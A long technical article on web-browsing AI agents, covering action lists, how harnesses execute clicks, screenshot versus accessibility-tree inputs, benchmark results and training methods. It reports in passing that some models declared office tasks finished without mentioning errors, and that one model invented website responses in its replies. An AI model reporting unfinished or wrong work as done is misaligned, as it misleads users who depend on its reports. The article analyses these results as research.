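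The fields an action includes also affect how many steps a task takes. WebFactory's typing action doesn't include a position, so the agent must click the city box and then type "Paris" as a separate action. BrowserGym's `fill('14', 'Paris')` does both at once. Some action lists mix identifiers and coordinates, such as *WebWorld* (2026), which uses identifiers for input fields, buttons and dropdowns, and coordinates for canvas elements and dragging.

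A harness can also save steps by accepting several actions in one reply. On the hotel form, the model could enter "Paris", choose three guests and click Search without reading the page again. This saves two calls to the model, but all three actions rely on the same observation. If typing "Paris" opens a list of suggestions over the guest dropdown, the second action may fail. *LoWAgent* allows only one action per step, but that action can fill in a whole form and submit it.

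### Does a shorter list help?

The prompt has to explain every action the model may use, and each additional action gives the model another chance to choose the wrong one. For these reasons, *OS-Symphony* (2026), which describes an agent for operating computers, argues for a short list of general actions and leaves out specialised commands such as one for setting a spreadsheet cell. The paper calls the best design an open question.

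Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on WebArena in *AgentOccam*. They removed the actions for doing nothing, using tabs, going forward and going to an address. They also removed hovering and key combinations, arguing that language models learn little about mouse positions and keyboards from text. The agent could click a dropdown option directly instead of opening the dropdown first. They added actions for taking notes, returning to the home page and stopping with an answer.

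The next changes removed scrolling and showed the whole page, merged repeated text, and kept only the relevant parts of earlier pages. Finally, they added two planning actions, `branch` to start a new subplan and `prune` to abandon one. The table shows success rates on 190 WebArena tasks after each change was added to the previous ones.

| Agent | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Original WebArena agent | 14.2% | 11.6% |
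| Shorter action list | 25.8% | 23.2% |
| No scrolling | 30.0% | 24.2% |
| Repeated text merged | 34.7% | 30.0% |
| Relevant history kept | 36.8% | 32.1% |
| Planning actions | 44.2% | 33.7% |

The shorter list gave the largest gain, with each model completing 22 more tasks. Much of that gain probably came from agents that kept working instead of giving up, so the length of the list may not be the main reason. On the full benchmark of 812 tasks, the original GPT-4 Turbo agent had never used four of the removed actions, and the others made up only about 16% of what it did. After the change, its clicks rose from 2,328 to 7,119, and its average task went from 6.2 steps to 13.3. The original Gemini agent had taken only 189 actions across its 190 tasks, about one per task before it stopped. The same step that cut the list also added new actions, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

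Removing scrolling is weaker evidence. Without it, GPT-4 Turbo completed 8 more tasks and Gemini completed 2 more. The researchers had noticed that agents tended to scroll up and down when stuck. On the full benchmark, showing whole pages roughly doubled the page text, from 1,652 to 3,376 tokens per step. *WEBSERV* also leaves out scrolling, and its harness brings the target into view automatically. An agent that works from screenshots of the viewport still needs scrolling.

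GPT-4 Turbo completed 14 more tasks after the planning actions were added, but it used them only 15 times across all 190 tasks. It also went back to the previous page 123 times, up from 24. The wording of the new instructions may have encouraged it to abandon bad routes, or the gain may partly be luck. Gemini used the planning actions 102 times and completed only 3 more tasks.

On the full benchmark, AgentOccam raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate from 16.5% to 43.1%. But on the 48 tasks that involve more than one site, successes fell from 8 to 7. These tasks are the most likely to need tabs or direct addresses, so the shorter list of actions may have hurt performance there.

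There is little later evidence that changing the list helps. *WebOperator* (2025) describes an agent that adapts its list of actions to the current page. With GPT-4o, this raised the number of WebArena tasks it completed from 74 to 76 out of 155. Checking each action and having the model propose several alternatives before choosing one brought the total to 85. In 2026, *SkillAny* still used the fifteen-action list, with tabs, hovering and scrolling, for every agent it compared on WebArena.

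## What happens between the model's "click" and a change on the page?

Suppose the hotel's developers have turned Search into a real `button`, and the harness has numbered it 42 and the city box 17. The model outputs `fill [17] "Paris"` and, later, `click [42]`. Both outputs are only text, so to carry one out, the harness has to parse it, find the element, scroll to it, check that it can receive the action, send the input, wait for the page to respond and report the result. A fault at any of these steps can make a correct action fail, often without an error message.

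### Parsing the reply and finding the element

BrowserGym turns the model's reply into Playwright code, or returns an error if it can't parse the reply. Some harnesses are stricter. The one Yin and colleagues used rejects identifiers that are written as bare numbers instead of quoted text, or that aren't in the current observation.

The harness then looks up the element that the number refers to. Zhang and colleagues' Prune4Web harness stores each element's CSS selector and XPath, two notations for locating an element in the DOM. According to Sweeting's *Closer to the Metal*, Browser Use stores more: the frame that holds the element, the browser's own number for it, its position, and some fallback selectors. These details help the harness find the element again after a script has rebuilt part of the page.

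### Playwright's checks

Playwright doesn't click straight away. According to Playwright's *Auto-waiting*, a click has to wait until the element meets four conditions:

- It is visible, meaning that it has a rectangle of non-zero size and no `visibility: hidden` style. A fully transparent element still counts.
- It is stable, meaning that its rectangle has stayed the same for two animation frames in a row.
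- It receives events, meaning that nothing on top of it would catch a click at that point.
- It is enabled.

Playwright also scrolls the element into view if necessary. It then clicks the centre with the mouse and waits for any page load that the click starts, according to Playwright's *Locator*. If this takes longer than the time limit, 30 seconds by default, the click fails with an error. The harness in *Back to Basics* (2026) rejects off-screen targets instead of scrolling to them. It produces training data, in which each recorded action has to match the screenshot.

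Before filling in a text box, Playwright checks that the box is visible, enabled and editable, but not whether something covers it. If a cookie dialog covers the hotel form, `fill [17] "Paris"` still succeeds, but `click [42]` fails. An agent that reads only text could complete the whole form before getting any sign of the dialog.

Playwright's `fill` also differs from typing because it puts the whole text in the box and triggers one `input` event, without any key presses. Playwright's *Actions* recommends a slower method, which presses one key at a time, for pages that react to the keyboard. If the hotel site suggests cities only after key presses and accepts only a suggested city, "Paris" will appear in the box but the search will fail.

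### Mouse input and scripted events

A harness can click in two ways. It can send mouse input through the DevTools Protocol at a point measured in pixels from the top left of the viewport. The browser treats this like a click from a real mouse, so the topmost element at that point receives it. The harness can also run a script in the page that sends a click event straight to the target element. The element receives this event regardless of the mouse position, even if it is covered or invisible.

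A page can check any event's `isTrusted` property, which is true if the browser generated the event and false if a script dispatched it. According to JetBrains' *isTrusted*, a copy of MDN's entry, the scripted `click()` method also produces a false value. A site can ignore events with a false value, and sites that try to block bots have good reason to.

Playwright offers both kinds of click, along with a forced click that uses the mouse but skips the check for covering elements. The table shows what each does when a cookie dialog covers the Search button.

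| Playwright command | What receives the click | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `click()` | nothing | an error after the time limit |
| `click(force=True)` | the dialog | no error, and no search |
| `dispatch_event("click")` | the Search button | the search starts, unless the site ignores scripted events |

Zhang and colleagues' harness tries a normal click first and falls back on scripted events if that fails. They added the fallback for sites built with complex frameworks such as React. It can make a click succeed when it should have worked, but it also lets the agent do things a person could not, such as searching before answering the consent dialog.

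Browser Use stopped using Playwright and now sends DevTools commands itself. Sweeting explains that Playwright's Python version passes every command through a separate program, so the agent, that program and the browser can end up with different records of the page. In rare cases, the separate program hung until the developers killed it. Sweeting reports that actions were faster after the change but gives no success rates.

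### Waiting for the page and reporting back

The harness must also decide when to take the next observation. In *cua-speedrun*, a set of speed tests for agents that operate whole desktops, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary systems take two to three seconds to return a screenshot after an action, which gives the application time to respond. When they cut this delay to between 2 and 28 milliseconds, screenshots sometimes came too early. In one run, GPT-6 Astra opened a Save As window that was missing from the first screenshot but appeared in the next, 5.8 seconds later, with no action in between. The faster system could make tasks take longer overall, because agents spent more time waiting and checking. A hotel search depends on a distant server, so it is likely to need a longer wait than a Save As window.

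If the action fails with an error, the harness can pass the error message to the model. Vardanyan recommends sending a specific message, such as "Element not clickable", with a fresh copy of the page, and instructs the model never to retry the same action. This works only when the harness detects the failure.

### Silent failures on the hotel form

The guests dropdown is a native `select`, and the browser draws its list of options outside the page, so the list doesn't appear in a screenshot of the page. An agent that works from screenshots clicks the dropdown, sees no change and clicks again. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes an agent that did this nine times before giving up. An action that sets the option directly, such as Playwright's `selectOption`, avoids the problem. It doesn't work on dropdowns built from `div` elements, which the agent has to open and click as a person would.

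Chromium treats a frame from another company's site, like the one that holds the card form on the hotel's payment page, as a separate target with its own connection. Sweeting notes that a harness can send input to the wrong place if it loses track of this. Even a mouse click at the right point may do nothing. In a test that Han ran without a model, three mouse clicks on a frame near the bottom of the window had no effect, but one scripted click inside the frame worked.

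When an agent clicks on a box and then types as a separate action, the text goes to whichever element has keyboard focus. If the click lands just outside the city box, "Paris" may go to another box or nowhere, and a screenshot gives little indication of where the focus is. In 15 of 70 development tasks, Han's agent entered the same text more than once. A single action that identifies the box and enters the text, such as `fill [17] "Paris"`, avoids the focus problem.

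Playwright's checks don't catch an outdated identifier. If entering "Paris" makes a script rebuild the form and identifier 42 now belongs to a "Gift cards" link, the link passes every check and the harness reports a successful click. Playwright's own way of referring to elements is safer because it searches for an element that matches a description, such as "the button named Search", at the moment of the click. If a script has replaced the button by then, Playwright clicks the new one.

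### Finding faults in the harness

From the outside, these failures look like bad decisions by the model. To tell the two kinds of error apart, Aggarwal and colleagues built a small desktop application that records every key press and mouse event it receives. They first sent it fixed actions, without a model, and compared the recorded events with what they had sent. With a widely used set of tools, 83 of 94 kinds of action arrived correctly. Among the failures, typing `<` produced `>`, and accented letters disappeared, so a search for "Orléans" would have become "Orlans". After the researchers corrected the software, all 94 worked in each of five repetitions.

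They then gave models simple instructions, such as clicking a coloured square, and compared each reply with what the harness did. The harness for Gemini scrolled up when the model's reply was to scroll down. The harness for Qwen3.5 released the Ctrl key before a Ctrl-click, and it carried out only the first action when the model sent several at once. These tests identify inputs that go wrong but don't measure how many tasks fail as a result. They also cover desktop software in general, not only browsers.

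### WebFovea

Han's WebFovea is the most detailed account of such faults in a web agent, and it links them to task success. Han entered the agent in the WebRetriever Challenge 2026, a competition with 100 hidden tasks, each of which involved finding a single answer on a live website. The agent came second with a score of 57 out of 100. It used Claude Opus 4.6 throughout. The model received screenshots and replied with coordinates, and never saw the DOM or the accessibility tree.

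Han divides each step into four stages. In parsing, the harness reads the model's reply as an action. In execution, it carries out that action on the page. In feedback, it reports the result to the model. In observation, it gives the model the information needed for the next decision. These stages operate within limits on what the agent may do and how often.

The largest fault was in execution. Han had adapted the harness from code supplied by the organisers. It sent the model screenshots of 1920 by 1080 pixels and treated the model's coordinates as positions on an image of that size. But the model's API shrank each screenshot to about 1440 by 810 before the model saw it, so every click landed at three quarters of its intended distance from the left and top edges. If the Search button is at (1600, 400) on the page, the model sees it at (1200, 300) and returns that position, so the harness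 clicks 400 pixels too far left and 100 too high. The error is small near the top left corner, so some clicks there still hit their targets.

Han noticed that none of 1,312 clicks had landed to the right of pixel 1440 or below pixel 810. A test image with six markers at known positions confirmed the cause. The new harness shrinks the screenshot itself, so that it knows the size of the image the model sees, and converts each coordinate with

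$$x_{\text{page}} = x_{\text{model}} \times \frac{\text{width of the page}}{\text{width of the image sent}}$$

and likewise for the height. With a factor of 4/3, (1200, 300) becomes (1600, 400). On one real page, the old harness missed three targets by 122 to 189 pixels, and the new one came within 5 pixels of each.

Han then ran the old and new versions on the same 24 tasks. The new version completed 20, up from 8, and failed none that the old one had completed. The share of tasks that ran out of steps fell from 67% to 4%. A difference this large is very unlikely to be chance, but the new version contained other changes too, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the coordinate fix. Han attributes most of the gain to that fix because misplaced clicks had kept the agent looping until it reached the step limit. The old version could also open any web address directly, an advantage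 the new one lacked.

In the parsing faults, the model sometimes ended its reply with special tokens that normally separate the turns of a conversation, and the harness typed them into search boxes. On a statistics site, the agent searched for one of these tokens along with its query and found nothing. The model identified the cause in its written reasoning but kept producing the token, because earlier replies containing it were still in its prompt. The fault occurred in 15 of 305 attempts (4.9%). Of the 13 affected attempts that Han could score, one succeeded (7.7%), compared with 41.7% of the others. Even if the tokens caused that whole difference, removing them would raise the overall success rate by less than two percentage points.

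In another fault, the model wrote several steps in one reply, including invented responses from the website. Once, the agent submitted an answer at the first step, without seeing any data. The harness now keeps only the first action in each reply. The prompt also told the model to end its text with a line break to press Enter, but the harness never pressed it. This affected 79 of 356 typing actions. On the hotel form, "Paris" would appear in the box, but the search would never start.

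WebFovea compares the page before and after each action, including its address, number of elements and text length. If nothing has changed, it tells the model so and names the element at the click point. The first version checked only the main page, so it reported no change when a click inside a frame worked, and the model abandoned the right approach. The later version checks the frame too, and if neither has changed, it sends scripted events inside the frame. This solved a task on an embedded dashboard that had failed in every earlier run. However, the comparison can miss changes drawn on a canvas, so a second click may repeat one that worked, which would matter for a "Pay" button.

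With a hover action and the coordinate fix, the agent solved four of five tasks whose answers appeared only in pop-up labels on charts. It had solved none of them before.

### From 31 to 57 points

Han submitted four versions to the competition, all with the same model.

| Date (2026) | Score | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 29 August | 31 | coordinate fix, dropdown action, hovering |
| 31 August | 41 | search for text on the page, going back, better sharing of tasks between workers |
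| 1 September | 46 | stray markers removed, filling a box in one action, pressing Enter |
| 2 September | 57 | scripted clicks in frames, 80 steps per task, retries when a call to the model fails |

The coordinate fix was already in the first submission, so it accounts for none of the 26-point rise. Part of the rise came from getting through more tasks, not from actions that worked better. The first version ran out of time after 79 of the 100 tasks, and the second finished 97. Han estimates that this explains about seven of the ten points gained between the two versions.

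Each score comes from a single run on websites that change. If the 100 tasks are treated as independent, the difference between two submissions has a standard error of about seven points. The total rise is much larger than that, but each step could partly be chance. Han never submitted the organisers' original code, so the official scores have no baseline from before the fixes. In a local test with the same model, the original code solved none of ten tasks.

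Most of the evidence for individual changes comes from sets of ten tasks or fewer, partly because a run of 100 tasks cost $170 to $230. It also comes from one developer and one model. The coordinate error depended on how one company's API resized images, and another model might never produce the stray markers. Han argues that the four stages apply to any model but has not tested the fixes on other models.

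Several changes failed. The model used a tool for checking a value against the page's text in five of six test tasks, but the tool corrected none of them. A rule that stopped the agent after six steps without a change on the page ended one task that would have succeeded and did not make any failing task succeed.

In their analysis of BrowserForge's failures, Tang and colleagues found that 29% of runs clicked the same point at least four times while the page stayed the same. They concluded that the agent lacked a signal that its action had done nothing, rather than a skill. Han supplied that signal on ten tasks where the agent was looping. The model acknowledged the messages in its reasoning but repeated the action. It solved none of the tasks and used the same 400 steps in total as without the signal. WebFovea's harness now refuses some actions after a fixed number of uses, such as a third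 page reload in one task. Han tested only one model on ten tasks, so the result may not hold for BrowserForge's smaller models, but it shows that accurately reporting a failed click doesn't always stop a model from repeating it.

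## Do agents do better reading structure or looking at screenshots?

An agent that replies with element identifiers can't make coordinate errors, WebFovea's largest fault, but it also can't press a control that the harness failed to number. Researchers have run the same agents on text, on screenshots and on both together, and found that the best input depends on the page, the model and the harness.

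### What each input offers

With text, the model receives a room price of €189 as exact digits and doesn't have to read them from pixels. The text can also cover the whole page, which could save an agent from scrolling through several screens of a forty-hotel list. Each control comes with an identifier, so the model chooses a target and the harness locates it on the page.

A screenshot works without any help from the site's developers. The model gets the same view as a person using the page, including the crosshair and the blue Search rectangle that are missing from the hotel form's tree. *WARC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of short website tasks, makes this argument for pages full of icons, widgets and canvas drawing. Its screenshot-only agent also used fewer tokens and fewer steps than the other computer-use agents in the comparison. The agent in *Surfer 2* (2025) also works without numbered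 boxes, replying with pixel positions on an unaltered screenshot.

Screenshots are also available everywhere. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on websites, phones and desktop computers. It uses screenshots as the standard input because some applications supply incomplete accessibility information or none.

An agent given both the page structure and a screenshot can read the price from the text and find the crosshair in the image. If the agent relies on numbered boxes, though, a control missing from the DOM list gets no box. *Probe to Act* (2026) describes an agent that instead matches elements to pixels while choosing an action, so it can check a candidate or find a target that the DOM lacks. Any hybrid agent also has to process more input and reconcile two descriptions of the same page.

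### Business software

*EntWorld* (Mo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compared all three inputs on six business systems, including EspoCRM, which stores customer records, and ZenTao, which tracks projects. The benchmark has 1,756 tasks, and a program checks each result by querying the system's database. The table shows success rates averaged over the six systems for the open model Qwen2.5-VL-32B and two versions of it that the researchers trained on tasks of this kind.

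| Model | Tree | Screenshot | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, untrained | 27.2% | 10.7% | 22.3% |
| Trained on successful runs | 33.2% | 15.3% | 48.2% |
| Trained further by reinforcement learning | 35.2% | 15.6% | 53.7% |

The trained agents did far better with both inputs, but the untrained model did best with the tree alone. Adding screenshots lowered its success rate by about five points overall, and from 49.3% to 23.0% on one system, OpenProject. So screenshots helped only after the model had learned to use them. The training probably included both inputs, since that is the benchmark's standard observation. If so, the single-input columns understate how well an agent trained on only one input could do.

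Mo and colleagues attribute part of the tree's weakness to older business software, where accessibility information is often incomplete or inconsistent. Results for the individual systems fit that explanation. On EspoCRM, which has standard components, the best agent completed 53.7% of tasks with the tree and 5.2% with screenshots. On ZenTao, it completed 14.4% with the tree, 19.3% with screenshots and 56.1% with both.

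The gain from adding a screenshot was much smaller on ServiceNow. When Enomoto and colleagues added one to the accessibility tree in their WorkArena experiments, the average input grew by about 700 tokens per step. Success rose by 1.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 3.9 for GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort and 6.7 with low effort, but fell by 0.2 for Qwen3-VL-235B. Seven of the eight model settings improved, so the benefit is probably real, but most of the individual gains are small enough to be due to chance. For the strongest models, switching to full HTML helped much more. WorkArena's tasks mainly involve forms, lists and menus, where a picture probably adds little to the text.

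### Documents, spreadsheets and slides

Screenshots matter more when the agent's output has to look right. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) presents KNOWS, a set of 110 tasks in which the agent searches the live web and puts what it finds into a Google document, spreadsheet or slide deck. One task asks for a deck on the history of video games for 12-year-olds, with a citation in the lower left of each slide and an image on the right. A task has about 25 checks, grouped into checkpoints. The table shows average scores, in per cent, for agents built on BrowserGym.

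| Score | Opus 4.7, tree | Opus 4.7, tree and screenshot | GPT-5.5, tree | GPT-5.5, tree and screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints fully completed | 6.4 | 16.7 | 20.6 | 21.8 |
| Average share of each checkpoint | 17.0 | 42.5 | 41.9 | 49.5 |
| Checks passed | 13.6 | 39.1 | 38.0 | 46.7 |
| Whole tasks completed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Claude Opus 4.7 gained 10 to 26 points, depending on the score. The largest gain was on slide decks, where it went from passing 12.5% of checks to 48.9%. A model that can't see a slide can hardly tell when an image covers the heading.

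Two other results make the 26-point gain less impressive. Opus 4.7 did unusually badly with the tree alone, behind both GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so part of its gain from screenshots may come from difficulty with BrowserGym's text. Changing the harness also made about as much difference as adding screenshots. Perplexity's Comet browser, running the same Opus 4.7, completed three whole tasks and passed 64.7% of the checks, 25.6 points more than the BrowserGym agent with both inputs.

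### One agent, different tasks

The page format that works best can change with the tasks, even when everything else stays the same. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested one simple agent with six page formats. Three are close to what developers use: the accessibility tree, a plain screenshot, and a screenshot with numbered marks plus a text list of the marked elements. The tasks came from WebArena and from VisualWebArena, a related benchmark whose tasks involve images. The table shows success rates with Qwen3-VL-235B.

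| Tasks | Tree | Plain screenshot | Marked screenshot and list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified ads, VisualWebArena (224 tasks) | 17.4% | 25.0% | 27.2% |
| Forum, VisualWebArena (203 tasks) | 14.3% | 7.4% | 14.8% |
| Forum, WebArena (104 tasks) | 26.9% | 19.2% | 22.1% |

Both kinds of screenshot beat the tree on the classified ads, but the tree came first on WebArena's forum tasks. The two forum rows use the same site, so the difference between them comes from the tasks.

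Wei and colleagues also measured how much these scores vary by chance. When they reran the same agent on the same classified-ad tasks, 12% to 14% of the outcomes changed, even though they had turned off random sampling in the model. One cause is that the browser gives page elements new identifiers in each snapshot. These identifiers are arbitrary numbers, but they can affect an agent that reads the page as text. When the researchers shuffled them on an otherwise identical page, Qwen3-VL-235B chose a different element on 12.5% of steps.

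From these reruns, they calculate that a gap between two inputs has to reach about four points before it means much. The marked screenshot's 9.8-point lead over the tree on classified ads is well above that. They also treat the tree's 4.8-point lead on WebArena's forum as meaningful, but the four-point threshold comes from a set of 224 tasks. At the same rate of changed outcomes, the threshold for the forum's 104 tasks would be nearer six points, so the tree's lead there is only suggestive.

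The marked screenshot never beat the better of the other two inputs by more than 2.2 points, which is within the noise. Similarly, the untrained model in EntWorld gained nothing from having both. WebArena may also favor text inputs, because its sites produce consistently good accessibility trees. Kwon and Lee chose it for the quality of those trees and warn that trees on the open web vary much more.

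### Delay and tokens

Extracting the tree can also be slow. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) timed Agent S2, an agent for desktop computers, on one task in each of nine applications. Building the accessibility tree took between 3 and 26 seconds, and took longest in applications with many elements, such as the LibreOffice programs. Adding the tree to the screenshot also added thousands of tokens to each prompt. With the tree, the agent needed more steps on five of the nine tasks and fewer on three, including the Chrome task, where steps fell from 11 to 8. With only one task per application, the differences in step counts could easily be due to chance, but the extraction times are direct measurements.

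These trees came from the operating system's accessibility interface. A browser's own tree is probably much faster to get, since pruning a WorkArena page using that tree took well under a second. Extraction time is therefore a good reason to avoid trees in desktop applications but a weak one on websites.

Screenshots don't always save tokens over a whole task, either. In Wei and colleagues' tests on WebArena's forum, the plain-screenshot agent averaged 22.4 steps and about 77,800 tokens per task, while the tree agent averaged 16.9 steps and 68,600 tokens. On the classified ads site, the screenshot agent used slightly fewer tokens.

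### Why older comparisons favoured text

For several years, the main problem with screenshots was that models had trouble pointing to the right element. In SeeAct, GPT-4V did much worse when it chose elements using labels drawn on the screenshot than when it chose from text options. Clicking accuracy has improved greatly since then. The results of earlier comparisons depended as much on clicking accuracy as on how well models understood the page.

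Weaker models still do worse with screenshots. In the desktop tests by Takeshita and colleagues, the open-weight Qwen3-VL-32B completed 7.0% of tasks from screenshots, less than half its rate with the accessibility tree.

The harness can also hide how well a model can use screenshots. *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 135 paperwork tasks in imitations of a hospital's record system, two insurers' portals and a fax service. In the benchmark's own harness, agents generally did better with the accessibility tree than with screenshots. But the tree labelled every control with a stable identifier, which real hospital portals rarely provide.

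They also ran two of the models with the vendors' own tools for operating a computer. Using screenshots in the researchers' harness, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 20 of the 135 tasks and GPT-5.4 completed 8. With the vendors' tools, they completed 49 and 36. Opus 4.6 also passed 88.9% of form-filling checks, up from 23.4%. Anthropic and OpenAI presumably train their models with these tools, and a harness that handles images or coordinates differently could cause many clicks to fail, as WebFovea's did. Part of the tree's advantage in this benchmark may therefore come from a poor match between the models and the screenshot harness.

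Leaderboard scores are poor evidence for either input. Abhyankar and colleagues list GPT-4 at 11.7% on OSWorld with the accessibility tree, and a 2025 agent built on Gemini 2.5 at 41.4% with screenshots. The later agent had a much newer model and 50 steps per task instead of 15, so comparing the two scores reveals almost nothing about the effect of the input.

OS-Omni gives a better idea of what current models can do with screenshots, although Shen and colleagues didn't run the same tasks with trees. Its tasks take people an average of 67.5 steps. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 68.5% of them, compared with 77.3% for people. On Linux, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon all beat the human success rate. The best results on iPhones and Macs were more than 25 points below the human rate.

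### Office work from screenshots alone

Screenshots are now enough for some demanding web applications. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) covers 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The model gets a short brief and some files, and edits the files with clicks and key presses. It can't read the document's text, the accessibility tree or the files themselves. Office draws much of its interface on a canvas, so a harness couldn't read a spreadsheet's cells from the page source anyway. A program checks the saved files item by item and gives partial credit.

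GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all had an average score of 98%, which doesn't mean they finished 98% of the tasks perfectly. Terra, Opus 5.5 and three other models lost no points to mistakes in clicking, typing or saving. Most of the points the leading models lost were on two tasks that involve following a drawn line. On the other 50 tasks, Opus 5.5 scored 100% and Astra 99.9%.

The remaining problem is that models misread values. Artificial Analysis examined the errors of seven models and found that misread values caused between 48% and 100% of each model's lost points. Among 400 finished attempts that lost points, 349 ended with the model reporting that the work was done and mentioning no problem. Running the task again helps only partly, because for four of the models, between 29% and 54% of the losses were on items they got wrong every time. A hotel agent that misreads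 a price or a check-in date could fail in the same way, confirming the booking and reporting no problem.

Differences between the tests could explain the gap between the 98% and the zeros in KNOWS, which also uses online office software. KNOWS tested older models, and its tasks take a person more than two hours, require searching the live web, and count as complete only if every check passes. Artificial Analysis supplied the files and scored each item separately. Its results show that models can operate an office application by sight, but not that the same models could do the research and design a good slide deck.

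Artificial Analysis also ran the tasks without a browser, giving the models the same files and a tool for running code. The top models scored two to three points higher this way, probably in part because code can read a cell's exact value. An attempt cost $0.087 with code and $0.17 in the browser for Terra, and $0.94 and $2.90 for Opus. On 25 longer banking tasks, each with about ten source files, code was about 80% cheaper for Terra and about 90% cheaper for GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model.

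### Which pages suit which input

Agents still do better with text on pages made of words and properly labelled controls, such as forms, record lists and discussion threads. The advantage is greatest on long pages. An agent can read a table of 200 bookings as text in one observation, but with screenshots it would have to scroll through the table and could misread a digit on any screen.

Screenshots do better when the answer is in a photograph, a chart or a canvas. Wei and colleagues picked out 71 of the 224 classified-ad tasks using a simple pattern in the wording of the requests. On these, the plain screenshot beat the tree by 22.5 points, and on the other 153 it was ahead by less than one. The case for using both is strongest on pages with unlabelled buttons or overlapping layers, and Vardanyan says designers combine the two inputs because of these gaps in the tree.

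Wei and colleagues tried five ways of switching inputs to suit the task, and none reliably beat using one well-chosen input throughout. Switching could help because one hotel site can contain a search form, photographs of rooms, and a map drawn on a canvas. A perfect selector, which picks a successful input whenever one exists, would have solved 43.3% of the classified-ad tasks, compared with 27.2% for the best single input. Much of that gap is luck, because running the same input a second time adds about as many solved tasks as trying a different one. A selector also learns which input works only from tasks the agent solves, and these agents solved few. Wei and colleagues expect the result could change with stronger agents.

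## How are models trained to operate web pages?

Developers train models for web tasks in two main ways. In imitation learning, the model learns to reproduce recorded actions. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks itself and learns from the results. Several recent systems start with imitation and then add reinforcement learning.

### Learning from recorded actions

For imitation learning, developers turn each step of a trajectory into one training example, which pairs the input the harness would give the model at that step with the reply the model should write. A successful search on the hotel form might take four steps (enter "Paris", choose three guests, click Search, report the result) and so yield four examples.

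The second example might look like this in the format that Tang and colleagues use for BrowserForge. The model receives:

- instructions that list the allowed actions and set a coordinate scale from 0 to 1000 in each direction
- the task, "Find a hotel in Paris for three people"
- the earlier actions, in this case only typing "Paris" into the city box
- a screenshot of the form, now showing "Paris" and "2 guests"

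The target is a reply of three lines:

```
Thought: The city is filled in, but the form says 2 guests and the task needs 3.
Description: Choose 3 guests in the Guests dropdown
Action: {"action": "select", "coordinate": [500, 417], "value": "3 guests"}
```

Training adjusts the model's weights to make this text more probable, one token at a time. If $y_{t,k}$ is the $k$-th token of the recorded reply at step $t$, the quantity to minimise is

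$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t}\sum_{k}\log \pi_\theta(y_{t,k}\mid q, h_{t-1}, o_t, y_{t,<k})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $y_{t,<k}$ for the part of the reply already written. Only the reply counts, so the model doesn't learn to predict the task or the page. MindAct's larger model learned in the same way, with a letter and an operation as its target.

This loss measures how probable the recorded text is, not where the click would land. A click at [505, 417] would land on the same dropdown, but training does not reward it.

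### Trajectories made by machine

Recording people, as Mind2Web did, is slow and expensive, so researchers have since mostly had agents produce the trajectories. *AutoSurfer* (2026) lists several such collections. AgentTrek turns tutorials from the web into tasks for an agent to carry out. Explorer contains 94,000 trajectories from 49,000 web addresses, and FaraGen contains 145,000 from 70,000 domains.

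Tang and colleagues built BrowserForge (August 2026) to cover as many different websites as possible. They took addresses from Common Crawl, a public snapshot of the web, and removed dead pages, nearly empty pages and sites that appear in the benchmarks. Up to 300 browsers then worked through the list in parallel. On each page, Qwen3-VL-235B read the screenshot and the accessibility tree, proposed three tasks and picked the one that looked most feasible. Its instructions ruled out tasks that needed an account or a payment. A second agent, built on Browser Use, then attempted the task.

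The 203,238 runs averaged 8.8 steps, and many of them failed. Tang and colleagues discarded runs that didn't end with the "finish" action, then had Qwen3-VL-235B judge the rest from the task and the last three screenshots. About 30% of the steps passed both filters. From these, they took 200,000 steps, or roughly 20,000 trajectories, and had another model rewrite the reasoning in a consistent style.

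Training on this data raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score from 29.3% to 38.0% on the 300 live tasks of Online-Mind2Web, as scored by an automatic judge called WebJudge-7B. To measure the effect of the filters, the researchers also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on differently cleaned data.

| Training data for the 4-billion-parameter model | Success on Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|
| None | 25.7% |
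| Raw runs | 24.0% |
| Runs that passed the "finish" rule | 27.0% |
| Runs that passed the judge | 29.0% |
| Runs that passed both, original reasoning | 31.0% |
| Runs that passed both, rewritten reasoning | 33.3% |

The raw runs didn't help at all. Each further row adds only six to nine tasks, which could be chance, but the whole rise from 24.0% to 33.3% probably isn't. The scores need some caution, because when Tang and colleagues examined 100 runs by the fully trained small model, only 11 ended properly with an answer or a "finish" action. The judge had passed a third of all runs, so unless the sample was unusual, it passed some in which the agent never reported a result.

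Training on more data can lower a model's accuracy. One small model averaged 38.2% step accuracy on Multimodal-Mind2Web without further training, 32.7% after training on 200,000 samples from older public collections, and 41.3% after training on the same amount of BrowserForge data. The two datasets differ in both the variety of sites and how the data was cleaned, so this comparison can't show which mattered more.

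Models can learn more from machine-made trajectories than from human ones. *MolmoWeb* (2026) describes a test in which people and an agent carried out the same instructions, and the model trained on the agent's runs did better than the one trained on the human runs. The paper suggests this was because people explore unfamiliar sites and take detours, while the agent could read the accessibility tree, which helped it go straight to the right control. BrowserForge also uses a teacher that reads the page's structure to train a student that acts from the screenshot alone. In a larger MolmoWeb test, adding 28,000 human trajectories to 106,000 machine-made ones changed the Online-Mind2Web score only from 22.0% to 21.4%.

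A model trained by imitation sees only the pages its teacher reached, however good the teacher is. If it types "Paris" into the wrong box, it may have no example of how to recover. Filtering out failed runs can make this worse, because those runs contain most of the pages where an agent got stuck. That may be one reason BrowserForge's model so often clicks the same point repeatedly. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how people supervised UI-TARS-2, a ByteDance model that operates graphical interfaces, while it worked. The model proposed each action, and a person accepted it or replaced it with a better one. The resulting examples start from situations the model itself gets into.

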